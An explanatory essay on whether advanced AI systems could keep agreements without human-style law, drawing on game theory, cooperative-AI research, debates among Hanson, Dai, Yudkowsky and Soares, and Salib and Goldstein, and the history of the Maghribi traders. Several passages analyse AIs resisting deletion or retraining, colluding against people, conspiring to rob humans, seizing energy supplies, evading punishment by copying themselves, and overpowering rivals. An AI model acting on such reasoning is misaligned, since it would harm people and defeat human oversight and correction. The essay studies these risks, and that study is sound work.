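# Whether advanced AI systems could coordinate with one another without human-style laws

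## What laws do for people, and what cooperation requires

Game theory, legal theory and AI research all bear on whether advanced AI systems could coordinate with one another without human-style laws. Human-style laws are public rules made by a recognised authority, applied by a third party such as a court, and backed by sanctions. In these fields, an agent is any system, human or machine, that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Companies have begun to deploy AI agents that act on their own and interact with other AI agents. Some writers think such agents could keep agreements without courts or police to enforce them, while others think any society of separate agents needs something like law. Knowing what law does for people helps in judging between these views, and an ordinary sale is a good example.

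### A sale on credit

Businesses often deliver goods before they are paid. A carpenter might deliver ten tables to a café whose owner agrees to pay in thirty days. For that month, she has neither the tables nor the money, only a promise from someone she may barely know.

Law serves four purposes in the sale. It supplies a rule for whatever the carpenter and the café owner left unsettled, such as who bears the loss if a table breaks in the van. It makes the owner's promise reliable enough that the carpenter can order her next load of timber before she is paid. If the owner holds back part of the price because two tables wobble, and the carpenter blames the café's floor, a judge with no stake in the sale settles the dispute. And if the owner refuses to pay, a court can punish the breach by ordering payment and sending officers to seize property.

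In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) describe how a seller worries that the buyer will never pay, while the buyer worries that the goods will be faulty or never arrive. Government-backed currency, credit cards and consumer-protection rules each reduce some of that worry, and they argue that commerce would be crippled without such arrangements.

The four jobs can be separated, though they are easy to mistake for a single thing because one legal system usually does them all. For example, a trade association may write the standard terms, a private arbitrator may decide the dispute over the wobble, and the only punishment may be that other carpenters hear of the unpaid bill and ask the café for cash up front.

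### Law, norm and convention

The same four jobs distinguish law from norms and conventions. A norm is a rule of behaviour that the members of a group uphold themselves, through approval, refusal to deal or punishment. The group supplies the rule and the penalty, and fear of the penalty makes promises fairly reliable, but often nobody has the authority to settle an argument over whether someone broke the rule. A convention is one of several workable ways of acting that everyone follows because everyone else does, such as driving on the right. It supplies the rule, and often the other three jobs don't need to be done.

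*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast 2012) models self-interested people living under a legal order with no central enforcer, such as a state. Individuals in the model independently refuse to deal with anyone who has done wrong, and the prospect of this collective punishment deters wrongdoing. Medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California are among their examples of places that apparently managed something similar. Elsewhere, Hadfield and Weingast criticize scholars for explaining the rule of law either by an authority that can impose penalties or by people's taste for obeying. The first explanation doesn't cover places that have no such authority, and the second doesn't say where the taste came from. Both gaps matter for machines, since a court may have no power over a piece of software and nobody can assume that the software likes to comply.

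A boycott fails, though, if people don't agree on who deserves punishment. If half the carpenters in town think the café owner cheated and the other half think the tables were bad, he will go on finding suppliers. Hadfield and Weingast therefore emphasize a shared public classification of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, maintained by an institution. According to Econlib's summary of their argument, this classification, not public enforcement, distinguishes legal order from other social order. Their "legal order" is wider than human-style law as defined above, because it can leave the punishing to the crowd. The model establishes that such an order can hold together once people expect it to, but not whether a given group would ever arrive at one.

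### A game in which cheating pays

Now take the law away. The carpenter and the café owner live in different towns and will deal with each other exactly once. On the same day each posts a parcel, hers with goods and his with cash, and neither can see what the other has packed. To cooperate is to send what one promised; to defect is to send an empty box. Each starts with 1. Filling the box costs the sender 1 and is worth 2 to the receiver. The result is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a situation in which private interest works against the common good. The carpenter's payoff stands first in each cell:

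| | Owner cooperates | Owner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Carpenter cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Carpenter defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the owner cooperates, the carpenter gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns her 1 more whatever he does, so in game theory terms it strictly dominates cooperating. The owner can reason the same way. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 2 each that honest parcels would have brought.

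Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. If both players cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, neither gains by switching.

Greater intelligence would not help the players cooperate. Each already knows everything about the game, so, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, more understanding or conversation would not help. The behaviour of current AI systems fits this analysis. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs and three related games. When the models played a game only once, they consistently defected, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

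A penalty helps if it is large enough. If a court fines every defector an amount *f*, defecting against a cooperator brings 3 − *f*, while cooperating brings 2. Defecting against a defector brings 1 − *f*, while cooperating brings 0. Any fine above 1 makes cooperation the better choice in both cases. If the court catches only half the defectors, the fine has to exceed 2 to have the same effect on average. A boycott that lowers the defector's payoff by more than 1 would work without a court, and so would the loss of that much future business where the two expect to deal again.

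### A game in which nobody wants to cheat

Two drivers approach each other on an empty road in a country with no traffic rules. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely; otherwise they crash. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, all-left and all-right. Once the drivers have settled on one, neither gains by switching, so they don't need police to enforce it. But they still need a rule for which side to take, because the game itself doesn't determine that.

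Conversation is often enough to solve a coordination game, though it is useless in the prisoner's dilemma. If one driver announces "left", the other follows, because the first has no motive to lie and the second has none to disobey. Coordination can fail when there is no time to talk, or when each side arrives with its own habit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of clashing habits using two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. One was trained on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Because the experiment was designed to produce a clash and the models are long out of date, these figures don't show how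 often today's systems would clash. They do show that two agents can share a goal and each follow a good rule, yet do worse together than agents with no special rule.

Many situations fall between these two games. When two cars meet at a one-lane bridge, for example, each driver would like the other to back up, but both would rather back up than crash, so they agree that one of them must yield but disagree about who. Talking may fail, since either driver can pretend not to have heard. A rule giving priority to the car going uphill would solve the problem, and where the slope is unclear, a neutral person could decide.

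The importance of each of law's jobs varies from case to case. On the open road, it is enough to pick a rule. At the bridge, someone may also have to settle a dispute. In the exchange of parcels, both parties know the rule but each gains by breaking it, so law's main jobs are to make promises reliable and punish breaches.

### Commitment

A commitment binds an agent to a future action so that others can rely on it. In Hammond and colleagues' definition, going back on a commitment must be impossible or leave the agent much worse off, and the commitment is credible when the other side believes the agent will follow through. A penalty clause makes backing out expensive, and a general who burns his boats makes it impossible for his army to retreat.

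In the prisoner's dilemma, whether a commitment produces cooperation depends on its form. If the carpenter binds herself to cooperate no matter what, the owner defects, takes 3 and leaves her with 0. If she binds herself to cooperate if and only if he does, he gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates. This is hard to arrange because her action has to depend on his, and she cannot see into his parcel. Dafoe and colleagues note that conditional commitments are usually hard for one party to construct alone, and suggest that most of those in use need everyone's consent, as a legal contract does. They list several other supports for commitment, including reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, and secure hardware. They also mention smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement's terms automatically, which could make a contract binding without a central authority.

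A party that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. Hammond and colleagues observe that ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files, becomes more profitable if the criminal can guarantee to restore the files on payment. They also recall the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It deterred because there would be little chance to override it once triggered, but for the same reason a mistake could have been catastrophic. A technology that made every promise unbreakable would enforce promises more strictly than law does, but without the discretion of courts, which will not enforce a contract to commit a crime and can sometimes excuse a party when circumstances change.

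### Cooperative AI

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can find and keep mutually beneficial arrangements with people and with one another. Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed the field partly because AI's famous successes had come in chess, go and two-player poker, where players have no reason to cooperate because one side's gain is the other's loss. Such contests are rare among possible games. If games are distinguished only by how the players rank the four outcomes, there are 144 games for two players with two moves each, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

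Cooperative AI research takes the agents' goals as given. Alignment is the problem of making a machine pursue its owner's goals, and Dafoe and colleagues describe it as vertical, between a person and that person's machine. Cooperative AI deals with the horizontal relation between parties who each have their own goals. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one, because two perfectly aligned agents will still clash if their owners' interests do.

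Dafoe and colleagues name four capabilities that cooperation draws on, all of which can be illustrated with self-driving cars. Understanding is the ability to predict what others will do and to grasp what they want and believe, such as whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. Communication lets one car warn those behind it of debris on the road. Commitment matters when a driver waiting for a parking space blocks the lane. She would let the others past if they could bind themselves not to take the space. Institutions are social structures, from informal norms to legal systems, that make the other three easier. Congestion charges are one example.

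The presence of institutions on that list matters to the dispute about law. Researchers who work on machine cooperation think it takes more than clever individuals, and Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions is the harder and more important part. Yet an institution in their sense need not involve a state. In file-sharing networks, users at first refused to share with people who gave nothing back. Designers could later write this norm into the software, which slowed service for anyone who contributed nothing, without a judge taking part.

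Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describe three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, the agents want the same thing but fail to act together, as with the two driving models. In conflict, agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Conflict need not involve violence; mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an example. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as sellers keeping prices high at their customers' expense.

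The authors expect greater capability to reduce miscoordination, since agents that communicate better will more often agree on a rule. They make no such forecast for conflict or collusion, where more capable agents may produce worse results because the problem is the agents' goals. Even systems that overcame the cooperation problems of humans might face harder ones of their own, much as adults can stop children from fighting and still fight each other.

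Two sellers who collude to keep prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, and competition law exists to make them defect. Agents that could keep any bargain among themselves without courts might need law less for their own dealings, while everyone outside the bargain might need it more. When merchants, programs or groups of AI agents manage to cooperate, it is therefore more useful to ask about each of law's four jobs than to ask whether they had law. That means asking what, if anything, picked the rule, made promises reliable, settled disputes and punished breach.

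## The dispute over whether AIs would need the rule of law

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) argues that people should care more about whether future AIs obey the law than about whether they share human values. He wrote it after a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that giving robots (his word for all AIs) the right values was very important, a view he thought missed the bigger picture.

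His argument starts with someone who has to leave her country and choose another. She would look for work she could do, goods she could afford and little danger of robbery or violence, and would hardly choose by reading surveys of the inhabitants' values. Their tastes would matter a little, since people who love hiking crowd the trails and people who like the same food make it easier to buy. But if they can get what she has only by offering her something she prefers, she needn't care much what they want it for.

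Hanson argues that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, a law that both sides accept lets them trade and settle quarrels without violence. Once robots are far more capable, he compares people to pensioners choosing where to retire. They have little labour to sell and live off what they own, so above all they need neighbours who respect property. Hanson expects those neighbours to be so rich that people could live comfortably among them, even if not in a central place in society. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that modest savings now and secure property rights later could keep many descendants alive.

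The second period depends on a condition that Hanson states but does not defend, which is that the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people. Pensioners abroad are fairly safe because the courts that would punish someone for robbing them also protect the locals from one another, and the locals would be worse off without those courts. If the locals had another way to keep the peace, they could let the courts decay without harming themselves.

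### Why the strong might keep a law that protects the weak

*Prefer Law to Values* offers little explanation of why powerful AIs would go on respecting the property of people they could easily rob. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay by a writer who at first doubted Hanson, tries to explain why they would. It argues that without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms, and the constant fighting leaves the group as a whole worse off. The essay describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated, so that a gang that robs a weak member has to face everyone else.

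Such a promise is hard to break for two reasons. First, conspirators who want to turn the group against a minority must recruit members who hold most of the group's power before anyone reports them, and each new recruit makes discovery more likely. Second, a successful robbery would set a precedent that could be used against the robbers. If a robber gains 1 and a victim loses 20, joining is worthwhile only if the robber's resulting chance of being among the next victims is below 5%. Neither reason depends on kindness, so both could hold among AIs that care nothing for people.

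The evidence for this is thin. Societies seldom plunder the elderly or the left-handed, but sympathy would explain that as well as law does. The essay therefore discusses people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Its author thinks the law protects even them to some degree, but admits to not having looked into it extensively.

The argument does not apply to an AI more powerful than everyone else combined, which need not fear the law. The precedent also fails to deter robbers if an obvious line separates their victims from everyone else, because they can expect the robbery to stop there. For this reason the essay favours a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, with trade and friendship between people and robots, and warns against giving the two groups separate laws.

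### Dai's reply

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, disputed Hanson's condition in 2019. He thought AIs would probably be able to coordinate with one another more easily, and on a larger scale, than people can. They might, for example, merge into one agent by combining their utility functions, which measure how much each AI wants each outcome. AIs that could do this would have no reason to use law to keep the peace among themselves, let alone law that also covered people. Dai concluded that, to the extent AIs had this ability, trying to preserve human legal institutions in the age of AI would probably be futile.

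He also drew a conclusion about safety. Some researchers want AIs to remain correctable, meaning that people can shut them down or change how they work. A correctable AI seemingly could not merge with one that refuses correction. If an AI's competitiveness depends largely on coordination, the feature that makes the correctable AI safer would also put it at a disadvantage.

The discussion that followed was partly about whether people fail to cooperate because they can't agree on terms or because they can't enforce them. In one example, everyone knows that country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion. Both could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the ten faces. But if B wins the roll, nothing stops A from invading anyway, so B's chance of being conquered rises from 90% to 99%. The two countries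 agree about the facts and would both gain from the deal, but they have no way to make A keep its word.

Hanson found it implausible that AIs would be vastly better at coordination, and remarked that even agents with exactly the same values can coordinate badly. Dai answered that designers will be able to try far more kinds of mind than evolution did, that some of those minds are bound to coordinate better than people, and that competition will favour them. Another participant objected that evolution often rewards those who enjoy the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai meant only cooperation with some means of ensuring that it is mutual. That answers the objection, but his prediction then depends on a mechanism that nobody has yet shown to work between powerful AIs.

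### Two questions in one

Hanson and Dai each answered two questions at once: whether AIs would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and whether the order they reached, with or without law, would include people.

One reader of Dai's post drew an analogy with European colonisation, imagining a Native American who registers his people as a nation and signs treaties because he expects to benefit from whatever laws keep the peace among the European nations. He would have been disastrously wrong, because although the Europeans fought one another constantly, they divided up much of the world more or less peacefully, and the law they shared did little for the people whose land they took.

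| | The order includes people | The order leaves people out |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs use law among themselves** | Hanson's hope: one law protects everyone's property | AIs respect one another's property and take what people own |
| **AIs keep the peace without law** | AIs cooperate by other means and want people to do well | Dai's worry: people lose the protection that a shared law would have given |

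Hanson's ranking of law above values has a problem if AIs don't need law. People could then no longer count on being protected as a by-product of law, and whether the AIs care about people would matter most.

### Whether AIs would need law among themselves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they first doubt that there would be several AIs for a law to govern. One AI might make a breakthrough and use its head start to overpower its rivals and control the world. They say this is hard to judge and don't predict it, but they think a plan for human safety starts badly if it requires several AIs to exist and have trouble coordinating.

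AIs can be hard to count because one program can run in a million copies. Yudkowsky and Soares count as a single AI any amount of machinery that "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows". By this definition, copies that all work toward the same end are parts of one AI. They regard the choice of words as mostly a matter of convenience.

This choice of definition matters because it rules out any need for law against theft or fraud within a single AI. Whether real copies would meet the definition depends on their goals. Two copies that both want as many prime numbers as possible to be discovered, no matter by whom, share a goal. But if the carpenter and the café owner each hire a copy of the same program to get the best price, the copies have opposing goals despite their identical code, and they face the same problem as in the exchange of parcels. Copies with the same goal would still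 need conventions, as the two drivers on the empty road did, but they could do without courts and penalties.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose several ways that AIs with different goals might come to trust each other, if more than one such AI exists. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds to see whether either planned to steal. If their minds were too hard to read, they might redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy. They might also fuse, or together oversee the building of a third AI that both trusted to represent their joint interests. The redesign might take a lot of work, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a guarantee that nobody will break a deal would be very valuable.

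Inspection and redesign would replace only part of what law does. They make promises reliable, and there is no need to punish breaches when AIs can't break their promises. But two honest AIs can still disagree about what they agreed to, as the carpenter and the café owner did over the wobbly tables.

The jointly built AI could handle that too, but then it starts to resemble a government. If its makers hand everything over to it and shut down, no separate parties are left to need a law. If they carry on as separate agents while it acts as a recognised authority that makes public rules, decides disputes and punishes offenders, they have human-style law in every respect except that no human takes part. The claim that AIs could do without law is therefore much stronger if the jointly built AI absorbs its makers than if it only supervises them.

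The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao (2024) of the University of Toronto made a more general argument in an Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*. He argued that governing people by law is valuable because they can hold and process only so much information, are prone to bias, favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and find it hard to coordinate spontaneously in large numbers. General rules help people work around these limits, so agents without such limits have less reason to value the rule of law. Chiao treated the rule of law as a social technology that may lose value as other technologies take over its functions.

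Chiao's argument works well for some parts of law. A speed limit is a crude rule that suits drivers who can't calculate the safe speed for every bend, and cars that could calculate it and share the result would need the limit less. The argument works less well where interests conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma, which greater intelligence does not solve. An agent may have a perfect memory and no prejudices and still want to keep the café owner's money. Chiao's argument is a reason to think AIs would have less need for general rules, and perhaps for judges who make up for other people's bias, but they would still need something that makes promises reliable when an agent could gain by breaking them.

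Agreements might even be harder to enforce among AIs than among people. One critic of Dai pointed out that people are easier to punish because their bodies make it hard to hide from the government or stay anonymous. A program that can copy itself to any computer in the world might break an agreement and vanish. The critic added that AIs could also find one another harder to predict, because their goals and ways of thinking could differ far more than people's do.

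To deter cheating, a court that catches only one cheat in twenty has to set the fine above 20 times the gain, and an abandoned copy of an AI with an empty bank account can't pay it. A boycott has the same weakness, because a cheat can come back under a new name. The difficulty of punishing AIs therefore counts against law as much as against informal norms. It's also less severe than it first appears, since copies need electricity and chips, and somebody owns the buildings that house the chips.

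Gillian Hadfield, who co-developed the coordination model of law in *What is Law?*, thinks that legal institutions have to solve this problem. In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (2024), she considers an AI agent that sells faulty goods or steals a deposit. The victim may not be able to find whoever started the agent, perhaps months earlier. Even if she does, that person may not be liable, because courts usually hold people responsible for what they should have foreseen, and the behaviour of such agents is hard to foresee.

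Her first remedy is registration. An AI agent would need a verified identity before anyone did business with it, just as workers need identification and companies need a registered name and address. The law would then either hold a named person or company responsible for the agent, or make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, with enough assets of its own to pay fines and damages.

Hadfield acknowledges that an agent might "disappear" and "reconstitute" itself, so someone has to decide what counts as one agent. She thinks law is good at drawing such artificial boundaries. For example, a company must have a name that nobody else has registered, and must formally dissolve before it ceases to exist. Yudkowsky and Soares count AIs by their goals, which helps to predict which copies will act together. Hadfield would count them by their entries in a register, which would give a seller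 who has lost her money a named party to claim against.

Hadfield's examples mostly concern agents that do business in a human economy. Her case is strong there, but it does not establish that AIs would need the same institutions to deal with one another. An AI that could check its partner's program before a deal might never have to track the partner down afterwards. The check would have to be reliable, though, and the program examined would have to be the one that later acted, since an agent that wanted to cheat might show different code.

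The size of the AI economy is a further reason to expect some kind of law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein accept that gossip and neighbourly norms can settle disputes in small communities where the same people meet repeatedly. They argue that formal rules become vital once strangers trade at a distance in complicated ways, as AIs and people would on an enormous scale. But this historical pattern comes from human strangers, who can't read each other's intentions. Whether it would carry over to AIs depends largely on how well AIs could inspect one another.

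### Whether the order would include people

Yudkowsky and Soares grant, for the sake of argument, that AIs might end up with property rights and a rule of law, but they still don't expect people to benefit. Human societies give animals legal protection only where it suits human values and tastes, such as limited laws for pets and ecosystems. Two AIs dividing up resources could agree to leave each other's things alone without having to declare that most of the Earth belongs to people, who could do little to resist.

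Reputation might protect people, since other AIs might take an AI that robs people for a thief and refuse to deal with it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody considers a farmer a thief for collecting a hen's eggs. An AI could likewise consistently respect the property of AIs and ignore the property of people. The coordination model of law supports them on this point, because it doesn't guarantee that the shared classification of wrongdoing covers harm to outsiders.

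People would also have trouble joining deals between AIs. If an AI proposed that both sides oversee the construction of a trusted third AI, people probably couldn't design a trustworthy mind themselves, and couldn't tell an honest proposal from one meant to cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human rule over superhuman AIs to a city whose laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice. They can't say when or how such a city would change, but they expect the humans to end up in charge and the mice to own little.

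The mouse city makes it easy to believe that a very lopsided arrangement won't last, but it's less convincing as a picture of people and AIs in the near term. Unlike mice, people can hire guards, keep accounts and understand an offer, and they currently own the computers that AIs run on. Rich and strong societies also contain many weak property owners who keep what they have. This may be because others sympathise with them, which AIs might not, or because it's difficult to organise against them.

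AI coordination would most weaken Hanson's argument by making it easier to conspire against a minority. Such a conspiracy is risky for humans because any recruit might report it, but AIs that could read each other's minds might know in advance who would keep quiet. Humans also hesitate to set a precedent that could be used against them later. AIs might bind themselves to rob only humans, which would cut each robber's chance of becoming the next victim from 5% or more to almost nothing. The line between AIs and humans would be about as clear as such a line can be. The easier it is for AIs to coordinate without law, the less protection humans get from the mechanism Hanson's argument relies on.

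Salib and Goldstein offer the most developed case on the other side, and it doesn't depend on AIs being kind or bad at coordination. They start from the present legal position, in which a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it whenever it likes. Suppose the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The company would want to switch, and the AI would have reason to resist, since it cannot pursue its goals once it is gone. Each side could attack, meaning try to disempower the other for good, or ignore the other and get on with its own goals. The payoffs are only illustrative, with the people's listed first:

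| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma on a larger scale, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 they would have got by leaving each other alone. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, but they choose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

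Some obvious legal remedies fail in their model. Threatening to punish a misbehaving AI adds little deterrence when it already expects to be shut down. A legal right not to be shut down would burden people without benefiting them, so an AI would doubt that people would respect it for long. A treaty in which both sides promised not to attack would be unenforceable, because a successful attack would leave no court in which to sue.

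They propose ordinary commerce instead. AIs would get the right to make contracts, own property, and sue for basic wrongs such as deliberate damage. Without property rights, they couldn't keep what they earned, and without the right to sue, people could use threats to force terms on them. With these rights, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Without enforceable contracts, such a deal is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 1 if both cheat, 3 if both perform, and 5 if it cheats a partner who performs. If the cheated party can sue, that 5 falls to 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

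Salib and Goldstein conclude that peaceful trade is worth more than conquest as long as there is no fixed last round. A successful attack yields 5,000 but can happen only once. Each exchange yields 3 to each side and can be repeated, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001.

The calculation is more fragile than they suggest because it ignores discounting, which means giving less weight to later gains. They say that including it would generally just raise the number of exchanges required, but that is true only if the discount is tiny. A constant risk that trade will end has the same effect as a discount. If each exchange has a one in a thousand chance of being the last, the expected total is 3 × 1,000, or 3,000, and it never reaches 5,000 however long the parties hope to continue. For trade to beat an attack at these payoffs, the chance of ending has to stay below 0.06% per exchange.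 That may be easy when the parties make thousands of deals a day, but not if AIs can foresee a time when people have nothing left to sell.

Whether that time comes depends on comparative advantage, which means being able to do a job while giving up less valuable opportunities than someone else would. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Although Alice is faster, she hires Betty because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its scarce chips for mathematics.

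The same reasoning implies that people would be in danger if an AI were short of energy rather than computing power. People can't eat chips, but they do need energy, so keeping them alive would use up the resource the AI wanted most. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. They also don't claim that their proposal would restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses and gained nothing from trade. The proposal is meant for systems of roughly human ability, within a wide range above and below.

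Even when trade is worth more than conquest, mutual attack remains an equilibrium because neither side wants to be the only peaceful one. Each side needs to expect peace from the other before it will choose peace itself. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could also help here. By granting AIs these rights, people would signal that they understood the value of cooperation and meant to choose it. This would help both sides settle on peace rather than conflict, much as a traffic rule helps drivers settle on the same side of the road.

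The article also argues that enemies have reason to bargain because war destroys resources. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% from fighting. Both would prefer a settlement that gave them 40% plus part of the 20% saved by avoiding war. Some deal is therefore always better than war for both sides, but people's share could be small. Suppose the AIs had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%. People could then expect about 1% from fighting, and the AIs would prefer war to any settlement that left people with more than about 3%. Hanson might be content with 3%, since that share of a vast economy could support a comfortable retirement. But the AIs would have reason to renegotiate as their advantage grew, and people would need some way to hold them to the original terms.

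Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player and all people as another, so their model doesn't address whether AIs need law among themselves. They think treating AIs as one player may be more than a simplification, because copies of the first highly capable AI might share the same goals and act as one. They would grant AIs some rights, but not a right to reproduce without oversight, since AIs that could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves might no longer have an incentive to stay at peace with people. They would also attach duties to these rights. For example, AIs could not improve their own abilities without human oversight and would have to keep records of how they use computing power. An AI that broke these rules could lose its property and its access to trade, but this threat works only while the AI still wants what people sell.

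## Traders and ranchers who cooperated without courts

People can punish a cheat without a judge or a police force by refusing to trade with them. This penalty deters only someone who expects to keep trading, so its strength depends on how much future business a cheat would lose.

### When repeated dealing is enough

The carpenter and the café owner both defected when they expected to exchange parcels only once. Suppose instead that after each exchange, another follows with probability *d*. Both adopt a policy of permanent retaliation, sending honest parcels until the other sends an empty box and only empty boxes after that.

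If both stay honest, each gets 2 now, 2 in the next exchange with probability *d*, 2 in the one after that with probability *d*², and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − *d*). A cheat gets 3 now and 1 in every later exchange, or 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Honesty is at least as good as cheating if

2/(1 − *d*) ≥ 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.5. The same threshold comes from dividing the immediate gain from cheating (3 − 2) by the difference between the payoffs from cheating an honest partner and from mutual cheating (3 − 1). At *d* = 0.5, the pair can expect one more exchange on average, so the 1 that a cheat gains today equals the 1 he can expect to lose later.

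This works only if the parties don't know which exchange will be their last. If both knew it was the tenth, each would cheat in the tenth, as in a single exchange. Being honest in the ninth could then not secure honesty in the tenth, so they would cheat in the ninth too, and the same reasoning leads back to the first. Under permanent retaliation, one parcel stolen in the post would also end honest trade between two people who both wanted it to continue. Milder policies, such as retaliating for a few rounds and then cooperating again, let trade recover from accidents, but they punish cheating less and so need a higher *d*.

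### What reputation adds

Most people spread their business over many partners, which weakens any one partner's retaliation. Suppose the café owner picks one of ten interchangeable suppliers at random for each exchange, and *d* is 0.8. He can then expect four more exchanges (0.8/0.2). If he cheats the carpenter and only she retaliates, he loses 1 in a tenth of those exchanges, or 0.4 on average. Cheating gains him 1 today, so he comes out ahead, even though *d* is well above 0.5.

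If all ten suppliers retaliate, he loses 1 in each of the four exchanges, so he gives up 4 to gain 1. Each supplier who retaliates adds 0.4 to his expected loss, so it takes three to deter him. Retaliation by the victim is direct reciprocity, and retaliation by people he never cheated is indirect reciprocity, or reputation. To deter him, at least some suppliers he didn't cheat have to hear what he did and act on it.

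### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt with pepper to sell in Sicily often relied on an agent there. The agent could run off with the goods, neglect the work or report a lower price than he had received, since the merchant couldn't see what the pepper had fetched. Historians know about these traders largely from hundreds of merchants' letters found in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom where people left old papers that might refer to God.

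In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif argued that Maghribi merchants kept their agents honest by forming a "coalition." They mostly hired one another as agents, shared news of how agents behaved, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member, so an agent who cheated one merchant risked losing business with all of them.

In one of several such episodes in the letters, Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money. He complained to a former associate that the man was ashamed to receive his letters, and wrote elsewhere that nobody would go into business with him. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) cites research which found that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in maintaining or extending his network.

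A merchant in Egypt accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, an agent in Tunisia, of holding back the proceeds of a sale. People who owed Yaḥyā money then refused to pay him. His name later appears on a list of people receiving charity, though that doesn't prove the accusation ruined him.

Khallūf ben Mūsā, in Sicily, sold a client's pepper at a low price and later sold his own for more. He had no legal duty to make up the difference and planned to do less business with the client in future, but he shared the gain with him. Greif thinks Khallūf was protecting his reputation with everyone else.

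People's reputations could also suffer because of what others had failed to do. Reason's *Trading on Reputation* recounts how Samḥūn ben Da'ud asked an associate in Egypt to pay two of his creditors there. The associate didn't, and the creditors sent traders around the Mediterranean letters condemning Samḥūn.

Greif argues that a merchant has a selfish reason to turn away a capable agent who cheated somebody else, if he expects other merchants to do the same. An agent in good standing can find another employer if he loses one, which gives him a reason to stay honest. An agent whom nobody else will hire lacks that reason, so he is more likely to cheat his next employer, even if his character is no worse than anyone else's.

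If merchants expect only the victim and those close to him to react, however, the cheat has as much to lose as any other agent, so an uninvolved merchant has no reason to avoid him. Greif thinks twelfth-century Genoese merchants were closer to this pattern and relied more on courts. His reasoning about the Maghribis also assumes that merchants could easily replace an agent. If nobody else in Palermo knew the pepper trade, a merchant might sensibly keep a man who had cheated somebody else.

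### What the traders used courts for

Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject the claim that the coalition existed. They say none of Greif's examples shows one, and that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. They do find a network of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally, but it had no clear membership and didn't exclude outsiders. In their view, the Maghribis combined reputation and law much as European merchants did.

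Part of the disagreement is about translation. Abūn's letter mentions what someone had heard about him in a "court" in Jerusalem, and Edwards and Ogilvie took this to mean a law court. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, means any place where people gather, and that the Hebrew for a law court is *beit din*.

Greif denies that courts could keep a distant agent honest, but he also says he never claimed the traders avoided courts. He says the sources his critics cite contain at most four lawsuits between Maghribis over agency, none before a Muslim court. In a collection of 745 documents, he counts at most six court records (about 0.8%) that might reflect such disputes.

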